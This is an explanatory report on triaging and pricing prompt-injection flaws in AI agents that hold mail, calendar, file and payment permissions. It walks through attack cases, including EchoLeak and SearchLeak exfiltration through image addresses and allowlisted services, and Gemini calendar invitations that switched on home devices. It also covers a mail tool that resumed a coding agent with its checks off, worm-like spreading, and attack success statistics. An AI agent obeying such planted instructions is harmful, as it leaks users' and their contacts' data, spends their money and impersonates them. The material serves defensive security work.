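# Assessing and pricing security flaws in AI agents that hold account permissions

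## How agents use account permissions and how flaws in them are reported

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through tools instead of only producing text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps its state between turns and carries out multi-step plans. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or paying at a checkout. Most of them are useless unless the agent can act inside somebody's account, so users give agents authority over their mail, calendars, files and money, known as delegated permissions.

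A security flaw in an agent lets an outsider use the agent's account permissions for their own purposes. Independent researchers report some of these flaws to agent developers, many of whom pay for the reports. Whoever receives a report has to judge what an attacker could reach through the flaw, how often the attack works, how severe the flaw is, how much it might cost, and how much the finder should be paid. Nearly all the other judgments depend on what the attacker could reach, which may not be known when the report arrives.

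The mail assistant, a hypothetical product used here as an example, has 200,000 users. It reads and sends their mail, edits their calendars, and may spend up to $500 per purchase on each user's stored card.

### Granting access to an account

In the past, users let a program into their account on another company's service by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and it got far more access than it needed. Users could not revoke one program's access without changing the password, which locked out all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposed the password and everything it protected.

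OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, replaces the password with a token. Suppose a user connects her mailbox to the mail assistant:

1. The assistant sends her browser to the mail provider's authorization server, the service that handles logins and consent.
2. She logs in there, so the assistant never sees her password, and approves the permissions on the screen.
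3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for a particular set of permissions and a limited lifetime.
5. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the mail service checks it before handing anything over.

The provider can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. This lets an agent keep reading mail while the user is away, months after they clicked "allow".

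The permissions on the consent screen are called scopes. Google's published list for Gmail includes one scope that lets an app view messages and settings, another that lets it send mail on the user's behalf, and a third, gmail.modify, that covers reading, composing and sending, everything short of immediate permanent deletion. Google classes the sending scope as "sensitive" and the reading scope as "restricted", which is stricter. A developer who stores or transmits restricted data on servers must go through a security assessment. Scopes divide access by kind of data and operation, and a few apply only while an add-on is running, but none limits an app to certain recipients or a certain purpose. A user who wants an assistant to answer her mail therefore has to let it send any message to anyone.

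Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* describes two checks on each request: the app must hold the right scope, and the user must have the right to the item. If Alice lets an app read her files, the app can open a document in her own drive but not one in a colleague's drive that she cannot open herself. The user's own rights therefore limit what an agent can reach through a delegated permission, but a finance director's rights are broad. The same guidance calls delegated access a poor choice for automation that runs with no user signed in, and recommends that such programs act under their own identity. An agent that works through someone's inbox overnight fits neither arrangement well.

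An agent often reaches an account through a connector, which is software that presents an outside service to the agent as a set of tools. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the most widely adopted way to build one. Under the MCP specification, the agent's side is the OAuth client and the connector is the server that accepts its tokens. The connector then has to log in to the mail or file service behind it, so there can be two grants between an agent and a mailbox, each managed by a different company. South found that this second login is largely unstandardized and often custom-built.

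MCP began without authentication, and its maintainers have been adding it since. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision requires clients to check the identity of the server that issued an authorization response, when the response includes that identity. This helps prevent tokens from going to the wrong party, but it doesn't stop a hostile email from manipulating an agent that holds a valid token.

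Stored cards work more crudely. The user enters a card number once, with the agent developer, a shop or a payment wallet, and the agent pays with it later. The shop and the bank receive a charge on a valid card whose owner chose to store it. The agent can exceed a spending limit written into its instructions if it doesn't follow them, but it can't exceed one that the card issuer enforces. The mail assistant's limit also applies to each purchase separately, so ten purchases could total $5,000.

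### Why the account provider sees the user

The mail service treats any request with a valid token as authorized by the user. South reports that providers often log an agent's actions in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. Agents that operate a web browser directly bypass scopes altogether, because they click through pages in a session where the user has already logged in.

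One technical remedy is to add a field to the token that names the agent as the acting party alongside the user who delegated the authority, so that the provider can record both. But basic questions about adoption are still open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to tell agents from people, how to handle delegation, and how to grant an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

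Even when a log names the agent and shows that the mail assistant forwarded a message for Alice, it cannot show whether she wanted that or a stranger's email caused it. This will make it harder to count victims later.

More consent screens may not help either. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex.

### Instructions hidden in the mail

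Attackers can exploit an agent's permissions through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. They listed email as one way to deliver the instructions, and described assistants that read such a message, then access personal data and send mail as instructed. They also pointed out that a program that reads and sends mail could pass the instructions on to the next victim, as a computer worm does.

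An attacker could target the mail assistant by sending an email that contains a passage meant for the assistant, perhaps in text that a human reader would not see. When the assistant fetches new mail, its software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the body of the email into one text and passes it to the language model. If the model outputs a command to forward last week's messages to an outside address, the software carries it out with the user's token. This is a zero-click attack because the victim does nothing beyond letting the agent run as normal.

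Both of Microsoft's checks pass without anyone stealing a token or guessing a password, because the scope covers sending and Alice is allowed to read her own mail. Chu describes this kind of harm as arising from the composition of authorized actions. Reading and sending are each allowed, and the damage comes from doing one after the other for the wrong person.

A language model can't reliably ignore instructions that arrive in an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why by comparing the problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has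 no such separation, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. Developers can train a model to favour some instructions over others, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that any of them will ever prevent attacks completely.

David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into misusing its own authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a computer company that rented out time on its machines. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named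 the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the records.

Hardy observes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when the company gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. Agents can go wrong in the same way. An assistant that only summarizes mail can be fooled into writing a bad summary. Once its developer adds a "send" tool, the same weakness can let an attacker leak the mail.

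The two cases differ in how fully the flaw can be fixed. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler each file together with the authority to write to it, so that the user's request could never use the compiler's own permission. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should limit what it can do when it is confused. He quotes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the mail assistant could not forward anything while reading a stranger's email, but it also could not do much of what people want a mail assistant for, such as adding an invitation to the calendar.

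David C also advises assuming, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the mail assistant, that means the mailbox, the calendar and the card. An assessment should start from this assumption, though the attacker's true reach may turn out to be smaller. The security organization OWASP now treats the problem as a separate class. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists "Agent Goal Hijack" first and supports the entry with a real attack on a deployed product.

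### Who is involved

Several companies can have a hand in one agent, and each can change different things after a report.

| Party | Part in the mail assistant | What it can do about a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| User | Grants the permissions; owns the mailbox, calendar and card | Revoke access, remove the card |
| Account provider | Runs the mailbox and the consent screen | Cancel the assistant's tokens |
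| Agent developer | Writes the instructions, picks the tools, runs the service | Remove a tool, or require the user's approval before it runs |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Make the model harder to fool, in every product that uses it |
| Connector provider | Runs the software between agent and account | Refuse or limit certain calls |

One company may fill several of these roles. The attacker doesn't need to hold any of them and can start an attack on the mail assistant with only an email address. The researcher looks for the same flaws as the attacker but reports them. People who write to the user are also involved, because her mailbox contains their messages and they never agreed to give an agent access to them.

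### From report to payment

A reward program, or bug bounty, is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. The company publishes rules about which products and flaws count, what testing it permits and roughly what it pays. Researchers usually have to test on their own accounts, which protects users but means that a report seldom contains direct evidence of what an attack would do in someone else's mailbox.

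The researcher privately sends a report with the exact input, the steps, the result and an argument about what an attacker could do. A triager at the company, or at a firm that runs the reporting program for it, checks that the flaw falls under the program's rules and hasn't been reported before, then tries to reproduce it. Agents often don't fail in the same way each time, as ordinary software tends to. If an attack works 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, a triager who tries it twice will see it fail both times in 16% of cases and may wrongly close the report.

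Once the flaw is confirmed, the triager assigns it a severity and an owner. Ownership of a flaw in an agent can be disputed. The agent developer may blame the model, and the model developer may answer that an agent that reads strangers' messages should not have been given a "send" tool. The owner works on a fix, and the company pays the reporter after triage or once the fix is released. The company may then publish an account of the flaw, sometimes with a CVE, a public identifier that lets users and scanning software track it.

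The report on the mail assistant describes an incoming email that makes the assistant forward private messages to an outside address without a click by the user. The attack worked in 12 of 20 trials, so its reliability, the share of attempts that succeed under the stated conditions, was 60% in the researcher's own test. The same email might also make the assistant change a calendar and buy things, but the researcher did not test either.

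### Severity, expected loss and reward

People often talk about these as though they were one thing, usually by reading the reward off the severity.

Severity is a rating of how bad a flaw is, given as a level such as "high" or as a score, rather than as an amount of money. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10.

Expected loss is one, and it always refers to a stated period. It is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

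expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

If a flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 loss within a year and a separate 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss for the year is $5,000 + $10,000 = $15,000. Two thirds of that comes from the loss with only a 1% chance of happening, so a guess about rare, large losses can outweigh everything the triager has measured.

The company decides how much to pay as a reward for a report. It may take severity and expected loss into account, but the amount also depends on the budget, the published rules and what will keep good researchers interested.

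A flaw's severity, its expected loss and the reward for reporting it can change independently. If the mail assistant had 200 users instead of 200,000, the flaw would do the same thing to each mailbox, so its severity could stay the same while the expected loss might fall about a thousandfold. If the developer switched off forwarding an hour after the report came in, the expected loss from then on would drop to almost nothing, but the researcher would still have earned the reward. If a second researcher reported the same flaw a day later, most programs would pay that person nothing, even if the severity and expected loss were unchanged.

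## Tracing what a compromised agent can reach

The report on the mail assistant shows only that private messages reached an outside address. The assistant's permissions cover far more than forwarding, so the triager has to work out what else the same email could have caused. For example, a forwarded password reset would let an attacker into a shop account, which the triager will miss by counting only what the researcher showed. But a triager who assumes the worst about everything will rate every flaw in every agent alike.

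A trace starts from the permissions and works outward:

1. List every permission the agent holds.
2. Turn each permission into the actions it allows.
3. Add whatever those actions open in turn, and repeat until nothing new appears.
4. Mark every point where a confirmation, a spending limit or an allowlist (a list of approved recipients, shops or web addresses) stops the chain.

The consent screen is a good place to start listing what an agent can reach, but it omits stored cards, the agent's saved memory, the permissions of the phone it runs on, and what the app does with the agent's answers. For example, a chat window that displays images from the web contacts an outside server each time it loads one, and an attacker can use that request to get data out. The list can also differ between versions of one product. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of Google's Gemini assistant, Nassi,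 Cohen and Yair (2025) note that the Android version may have tools that the iPhone and web versions lack.

In step 2, the triager lists the concrete actions each permission allows and notes which details an attacker could set. For example, "send mail" covers replying, forwarding and writing to anyone, and the attacker could choose the recipient, text and attachments. This follows David C's advice to assume that the attacker can call every tool directly.

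Step 3 is a loop:

R₀ = the actions the attacker can trigger directly

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus every effect whose requirements are all in Rₙ and which no control blocks

The loop ends when a round adds nothing. Many effects have more than one requirement. To steal a message, an attacker needs the agent to read it and a way to send it out, so an agent that can read everything but has no outside contact leaks nothing. Willison (2025) calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and expects the same kind of theft wherever the three occur together. Checking for all three is a quick test for theft, but it misses damage that doesn't require sending data out, such as deleting appointments or spending money.

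A control counts as a stop in step 4 only if the attacker's text can't make the agent bypass it. A spending limit qualifies if the card issuer enforces it, but not if it exists only in the agent's instructions. A confirmation qualifies if the user sees the real action and recipient before approving. Filters that try to recognize malicious text only lower the attack's success rate, so their effect belongs in the measurement of reliability.

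### Why a mailbox reaches beyond mail

Many online services treat control of a mailbox as proof of identity. When someone forgets a shop password, the shop emails a reset link to the address on file, and whoever opens the link can set a new password. An attacker who can make an agent forward mail can use old receipts to find a shop where the user has an account, request a reset, and have the agent forward the link. The attacker can then get into the shop account, even though the shop never granted the agent access and doesn't appear on any consent screen.

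The takeover fails if the link expires before the agent handles the attacker's email, or if the shop also requires a code from the user's phone. A one-time code sent by email does not prevent it, because the code arrives in the same mailbox. An agent with a scope such as gmail.modify could also move the shop's "your password has changed" notice to the trash before the user sees it.

An attacker who controls an agent with permission to send mail can impersonate the account's owner. The messages come from the owner's real account, so they pass the checks that mail services use to catch forged senders, and they can continue an existing conversation. A customer who receives new bank details halfway through a discussion of an invoice has little reason to doubt them, and may lose money without ever having used an AI agent.

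### What each permission adds

| Permission | Direct effect of misuse | What it can open | What may limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Exposes messages, contacts and attachments | Password resets, emailed codes, material for fraud | The attacker still needs a way to get the data out |
| Send mail | Messages to anyone in the owner's name | Fraud against contacts; a way out for whatever the agent can read; delivery to other agents | Approval before sending; a list of allowed recipients |
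| Calendar | Shows where the owner will be and with whom; false or missing events | Invitations that carry text to other people's agents | Approval before changes; the owner can restore events once she notices |
| Files | Exposes or alters documents, including those that colleagues shared | Passwords saved in documents; shared files that other agents read | The user's own access rights; backups |
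| Payments | Spends money | Goods or gift cards for the attacker | Limits at the card issuer; checks by the shop; refunds |

The harm from reading is the hardest of these to put an upper limit on, even though reading changes nothing in the account. The mail assistant can spend at most $500 per purchase, so the triager can multiply that by a plausible number of purchases. But a message might contain a lunch order or the password to a company's payroll, and the triager usually can't open it to check.

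Even within a single permission, reading data can do more harm than changing it. Nassi and colleagues rated deleting a calendar event as a minor harm, because the owner can reschedule it, and leaking meeting details as a severe one.

Assessors also need to consider permissions together. Removing "send" from an agent that can read mail prevents theft only if the data has no other way to leave, and Microsoft's experience with Copilot suggests that other routes are easy to overlook.

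### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by fetching relevant material from their mail, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that it couldn't send mail by itself. A list of its permissions in early 2025 would have included broad read access but no obvious way to send data out.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack began with an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions seemed to address the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The email also covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot would fetch it for many different questions. When the employee asked about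 one of those topics, Copilot read the email together with the other material it had fetched. It then followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive item and put it in the web address of an image. When the chat window loaded the image, the request sent the item to the attacker.

Microsoft had put two controls on this path: it removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and it let the chat window load images only from an allowlist of domains. The link removal missed some ways of writing a link. The allowlist worked until the researchers found that it included a Teams service that would fetch any address they supplied. Their first version of the attack needed the employee to click a link, a later one needed her to accept an invitation to a website, and the final one needed neither. A triager who received the first version could reasonably have decided that the attack stopped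 unless the employee clicked, but that judgment would soon have been wrong.

The final version still depends on the employee asking Copilot something. That is normal use, so the attack counts as zero-click.

Aim Labs demonstrated the whole path against the real product. Ravia also claims that the attack could leak any data in Copilot's context, but this is an inference from how the path works. The context consists of the conversation so far, whatever Copilot has fetched for it, and a few details loaded at the start, such as the user's name. That is much less than the employee is allowed to open, although an attacker could collect more over several conversations.

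Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before anyone published it. Ravia reports that Aim Labs knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* likewise cites Microsoft's disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers could hardly have noticed an attack, because the email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Readers could easily take this to mean that criminals used it, but the only known attackers were the researchers.

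A similar flaw, CVE-2026-42824, turned up in Copilot's enterprise search a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack in which the victim receives a link to a genuine Microsoft address with instructions in the search query. If she clicks it, Copilot follows the instructions, searches her mail and puts the result into an image address. Microsoft neutralized such images once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image. An allowlist again let the request through, this time because it included Bing, whose image search would fetch an attacker's address.

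In both flaws, the allowlist included a Microsoft service that would contact any address an outsider chose. The triager should therefore check whether anything on an allowlist can forward data elsewhere before recording the allowlist as a barrier.

The worked example in Varonis's report leaks a single email title containing a security code. Varonis also lists the text of emails, meeting details, company files and account takeover among the flaw's implications. Reaching the email text, meetings and files would take little beyond what the example shows, since Copilot searches with the victim's own access. Account takeover would be harder, because the attacker would have to use the stolen code at some other service before it expired and would usually need the password as well.

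Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes the impact as information disclosure. That doesn't contradict Varonis, because Microsoft classified what happens inside Copilot, and a takeover would happen outside it. A triager who copies the vendor's impact category into a reach assessment will leave out effects outside Copilot.

Microsoft's entry for exploitation of the SearchLeak flaw is "No". But an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes. A reader could easily take this to mean that thefts occurred, and someone counting incidents could record it as a theft.

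### Calendar invitations and Gemini

The Copilot attacks only extracted information, but Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to take actions. They used only their own accounts to send meeting invitations with instructions in the titles. When a recipient asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the titles and the instructions in them.

Google had built Gemini with separate agents for the calendar, the home and the phone, and only a central model could start them. A hijacked calendar agent therefore couldn't switch on the boiler directly. But its output went to the central model, and the researchers wrote instructions that took effect only after the user's next message. When the user typed something like "thanks", the central model started the home agent.

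In this way, a calendar entry led to windows being opened and a boiler and lights being switched on. On Android phones, it also started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video and opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. The researchers extracted the titles of six meetings and, using a malicious email instead of an invitation, the subject line of one message. They also deleted and added calendar events, which are the only effects that a trace limited to the calendar's own functions would have found.

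Nassi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios, but their paper describes new demonstrations of only 11. In one test, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding page with a link, and they infer from this that phishing would work. For disinformation planted in Gemini's memory, they rely on earlier work by the researcher Johann Rehberger. The last scenario is a worm that would collect a victim's contacts and mail itself to them. They did not build it, but they argue that it is possible based on the leak of the subject line.

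Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its full statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair published on their project page. That description fits the worm but not the boiler attack, which ran on Google's production assistant. Neither the researchers nor Google reported any victims.

When the researchers reported the flaws in February 2025, users could already set their calendars to accept invitations only from known senders, which blocks strangers but not colleagues or former partners. Google has since added confirmations for sensitive operations, including those that control devices or cross from one app to another. A trace of Gemini today would therefore differ from one made then, so any reach assessment should state its date and the product version.

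### An email that starts a coding agent

AgenticMail is software that gives AI agents their own email addresses and phone numbers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57495* (2026), a record in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, one of its functions responded to incoming mail by resuming the operator's session in Claude Code, a coding agent. Any outside email that reached a particular inbox could trigger this. The software passed the sender, subject and a preview of the message to the agent and resumed the session with the usual permission checks switched off. The function didn't verify that the sender was the operator, although a neighbouring function that handled replies did.

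The agent could run commands, edit files, fetch web pages and use the mail tools, all under the operator's identity. It could therefore reach anything the operator keeps on the machine or can log in to from it, which might include source code, saved passwords and customers' systems. None of the agent's actions required confirmation (step 4), because the software had turned confirmations off.

It is less clear how far an attacker would get in practice. Because of the missing check, a stranger's email starts the session, but the attack succeeds only if the agent then follows the email's instructions. The INCIBE record contains no test of that, and it neither mentions victims nor rules them out. Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once and look for misuse across its own service. Each AgenticMail operator has to install a fixed version and remains exposed until then.

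### Attacks that last or spread

The damage in all these attacks could be over in minutes, but some agents save notes between sessions. Instructions that get into those notes can affect the agent's behaviour long after the user has deleted the email. Chu describes a document from a routine web search that corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Rehberger's work on Gemini is evidence that attackers can plant instructions in the memory of a widely used assistant.

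It is hard to say how often this would work on a mail agent. Chu reports that one research attack, MINJA, got false entries into agents' memory with 98.2% success. But MINJA did this by querying the agent, which a stranger who can only email somebody else's assistant can't do. Chu also found no benchmark that covers attacks lasting across sessions, so a triager has little to compare a report against.

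An attack can persist without a memory feature. If a calendar event has instructions in its title, the agent reads them again whenever the user asks about that week. For each effect in the trace, the triager should ask whether it would survive the end of the session, the deletion of the original email and the cancellation of the agent's token, as a stolen password would.

An attack spreads when a hijacked agent sends the malicious text on to people whose own agents then read it. Whether it dies out depends on the average number of new victims that each victim produces:

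m = c × s × r

Here c is the number of contacts the agent writes to, s is the share of them who use a vulnerable agent, and r is the attack's reliability. Suppose the mail assistant writes to 50 contacts and the attack works 60% of the time. If 2% of the contacts use the assistant, m = 50 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.6. The attack then fades, and one starting victim leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 victims, including the first. If 10% of the contacts use it, m is 3 and the number of new victims triples with each round until the attack runs short of users. The share could be well above 10% in a company that gives the assistant to all its staff.

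However, the 60% comes from a test of forwarding. For an attack to spread, the agent would also have to reproduce the malicious instructions accurately enough for them to work again, which it may well do less often. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier research worm, Morris-II, that moved between AI-powered applications, but no one has reported any of the four flaws here spreading from one user to another.

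### The mail assistant's reach

Suppose the developer of the mail assistant finds that the assistant also keeps notes on each user's preferences from one session to the next, and that it doesn't ask for approval before sending a message or changing a calendar event.

The table grades each chain by its least certain step. "Demonstrated" means someone produced the effect on the mail assistant itself and recorded the conditions. "Likely" means the remaining steps use functions the assistant is known to have, the same or a closely comparable attack has already triggered those functions, and no known control stops them. "Possible" covers any chain with a step that nobody has shown on a comparable product, or that depends on a control failing or another person making a mistake.

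Calendar changes count as likely because a similar attack worked on Gemini. Purchases count only as possible because no comparable test has made an agent buy anything, and the shop or card issuer might refuse the charge.

| Grade | Effect | Basis | What could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Forwards private messages to an outside address | 12 of 20 trials in the researcher's own test | Nothing known |
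| Likely | Finds and forwards particular messages, such as reset links and one-time codes | Same reading and sending tools as in the test | Codes and links may expire first |
| Likely | Sends the attacker's text to contacts in the owner's name | The assistant already sends to a recipient the attacker chose | Nothing known |
| Likely | Gives the attacker an outside account that needs only email for a password reset | Follows from forwarding the reset link | Expiry of the link; the owner notices |
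| Likely | Deletes, adds or changes calendar events | Nassi and colleagues deleted and added events through Gemini | Nothing known; the owner can undo it |
| Possible | Buys things with the stored card, at up to $500 per purchase | The permission exists, but nobody has tested it | Checks by the shop or card issuer |
| Possible | Gives the attacker an outside account with a second login check | Needs a code from the user's phone as well | The second check |
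| Possible | Leads a contact to pay a false invoice | Follows from sending in the owner's name | The contact checks by phone |
| Possible | Leaves instructions in the saved notes that act in later sessions | Earlier work on Gemini's memory; untested from an email to this assistant | The assistant may not save text from incoming mail |
| Possible | Spreads to other users' assistants | The assistant both reads and sends mail | Few contacts use it; the copied text may not work |

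## Measuring how often an attack works

The same email worked on the mail assistant in only 12 of 20 trials because a language model gives each possible next token a probability and then usually picks among them at random. In one run it may only summarize the email, while in the next it may begin with a command to forward a message. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that a contest run by the security company Pangea, with nearly 330,000 attempts, showed that a failed attack can later succeed with identical content.

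Results vary for reasons other than chance, too. The model also reads the user's request and any other mail the assistant has fetched, so the same attack email can be more likely to work in one mailbox than in another. The developer may also change the model or a filter between two trials.

### What the researcher has to record

A reliability of 60% holds only for the conditions of the test, so the report has to state them.

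| Condition | In the mail assistant's report |
|---|---|
| Model version | The release in use on the day of the test |
| Settings | Extended thinking (written-out reasoning before the model acts) off; standard filters on |
| Permissions | Mail, calendar and card; no approval before sending |
| User task | The routine check for new mail |
| Trials | 20, each in a fresh session |
| Success | A private message from the test mailbox arrives at the outside address |

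Settings can matter as much as the model. Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 5 and some older models in its July 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. In coding tasks, attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with extended thinking on and 17.44% with it off. In web browsing, the effect was reversed, at 31.5% with it on and 17.8% with it off. A triager therefore can't correct for a different setting and has to test with the one that users have.

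The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents, includes a test of Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%. The mail assistant's 60% rate for forwarding is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for calendar changes or purchases.

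Researchers should decide what counts as a success before the first trial. Otherwise they may be tempted to count a run in which the assistant drafted the forwarded message but never sent it. In benchmarks, a program usually checks the agent's tool calls or the state of the test environment, according to *AutoPI* (2026). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. *SIR* (2026) uses the term "joint success" for runs in which the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task. Each added requirement can lower the measured success rate without making the agent any safer.

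A few harmless emails make a useful control, because only a control will reveal whether a mail assistant sometimes forwards messages for no reason. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested a mail summarizer on both harmless and malicious emails, after first fixing the success criteria.

### What 20 trials can establish

The true rate is the share of successes the attack would reach over an endless run of trials under the same conditions. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

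(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval is centered at 0.584 and extends 0.197 either way, from about 39% to 78%. These trials therefore don't show whether the attack works more than half the time. With 60 successes in 100 trials, the interval would run from just over 50% to 69%, which is barely enough to conclude that it does.

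A triager who tries the email 20 times without success shouldn't dismiss the report either. An attack that works 14% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so success rates up to about 14% are still plausible.

These calculations assume that the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance and reported all of them. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 24% chance of succeeding in at least 10 of 20 trials. If the researcher runs three sets of 20 trials and reports only the best, the chance of reporting at least 10 successes rises to 57%. A triager can guard against this by running new trials and counting only those.

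### When the attacker tries again

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time and is tried 50 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing, so a low success rate per attempt is little reassurance.

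But the 5% may be an average over very different cases. Suppose the attack always works on one mailbox in 20, because of some setting there, and never on the others. The average is still 5%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen user are no more likely to succeed than one attempt. Published results lie between this extreme and fully independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for one and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports them for one and 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and Anthropic's July card reports them for one and 15 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

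| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, if independent | Repeated attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 99% after 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | Almost 100% after 200 | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% after 15 | 20.0% |

All three reported figures are lower than the formula predicts because attacks succeed far more often in some test scenarios than in others. In an extreme case from the July card, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded when Opus 5 operated a computer with thinking on. All of those successes, about 15, came from one of the 14 scenarios.

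Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from failures, and the formula can then underestimate the success rate. In *IterInject* (2026), an automated attacker broke 635 test cases across four models, 616 of them only after revising the original attack. *BrowseSafe++* includes a similar test with up to 64 attempts per task, in which the success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65%. Independent repeats of the original attacks would have reached about 27%, so much of the rise probably came from revising the attacks.

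An attacker who emails someone's mail assistant usually can't see how it responded. But anyone can open their own account with the assistant, test the attack there and send the finished email to someone else. Failed attempts on real users are riskier, because a user might notice one or the developer might block the email for everybody.

An attacker can also email many people once each. If the attack works 5% of the time, emailing 1,000 people produces 50 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

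### Current attack rates

Published attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attackers adapted their attacks to the model being tested or replayed a fixed set. They also differ in whether they give the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models using a fixed set of attacks. The researchers built a game around ten agent applications, in which 947 players produced 194,331 different attacks on seven models. They selected 210 of the strongest attacks and ran each one five times on every model. Players had adapted these attacks to the models in the game, but nobody adapted them to the others.

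Each model's result is an average score from 0 to 1 for how closely its output matched the attacker's aim. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.34, the best of the open-weight models, but this doesn't mean that 34% of attacks succeeded. Reasoning before answering improved most models' scores, and size made no meaningful difference. The confidence intervals come from resampling repeated runs, so they cover random variation in the models' outputs but not the choice of attacks. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would fetch the malicious text.

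Dziemian and colleagues let people adapt their attacks to the models. In their contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack before submitting it for judging, and they submitted about 67,600. The overall success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

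The researchers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attacker with a single turn, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This seems too strong to me for the averages, because they include many beginners' failures and a skilled attacker could do better.

 

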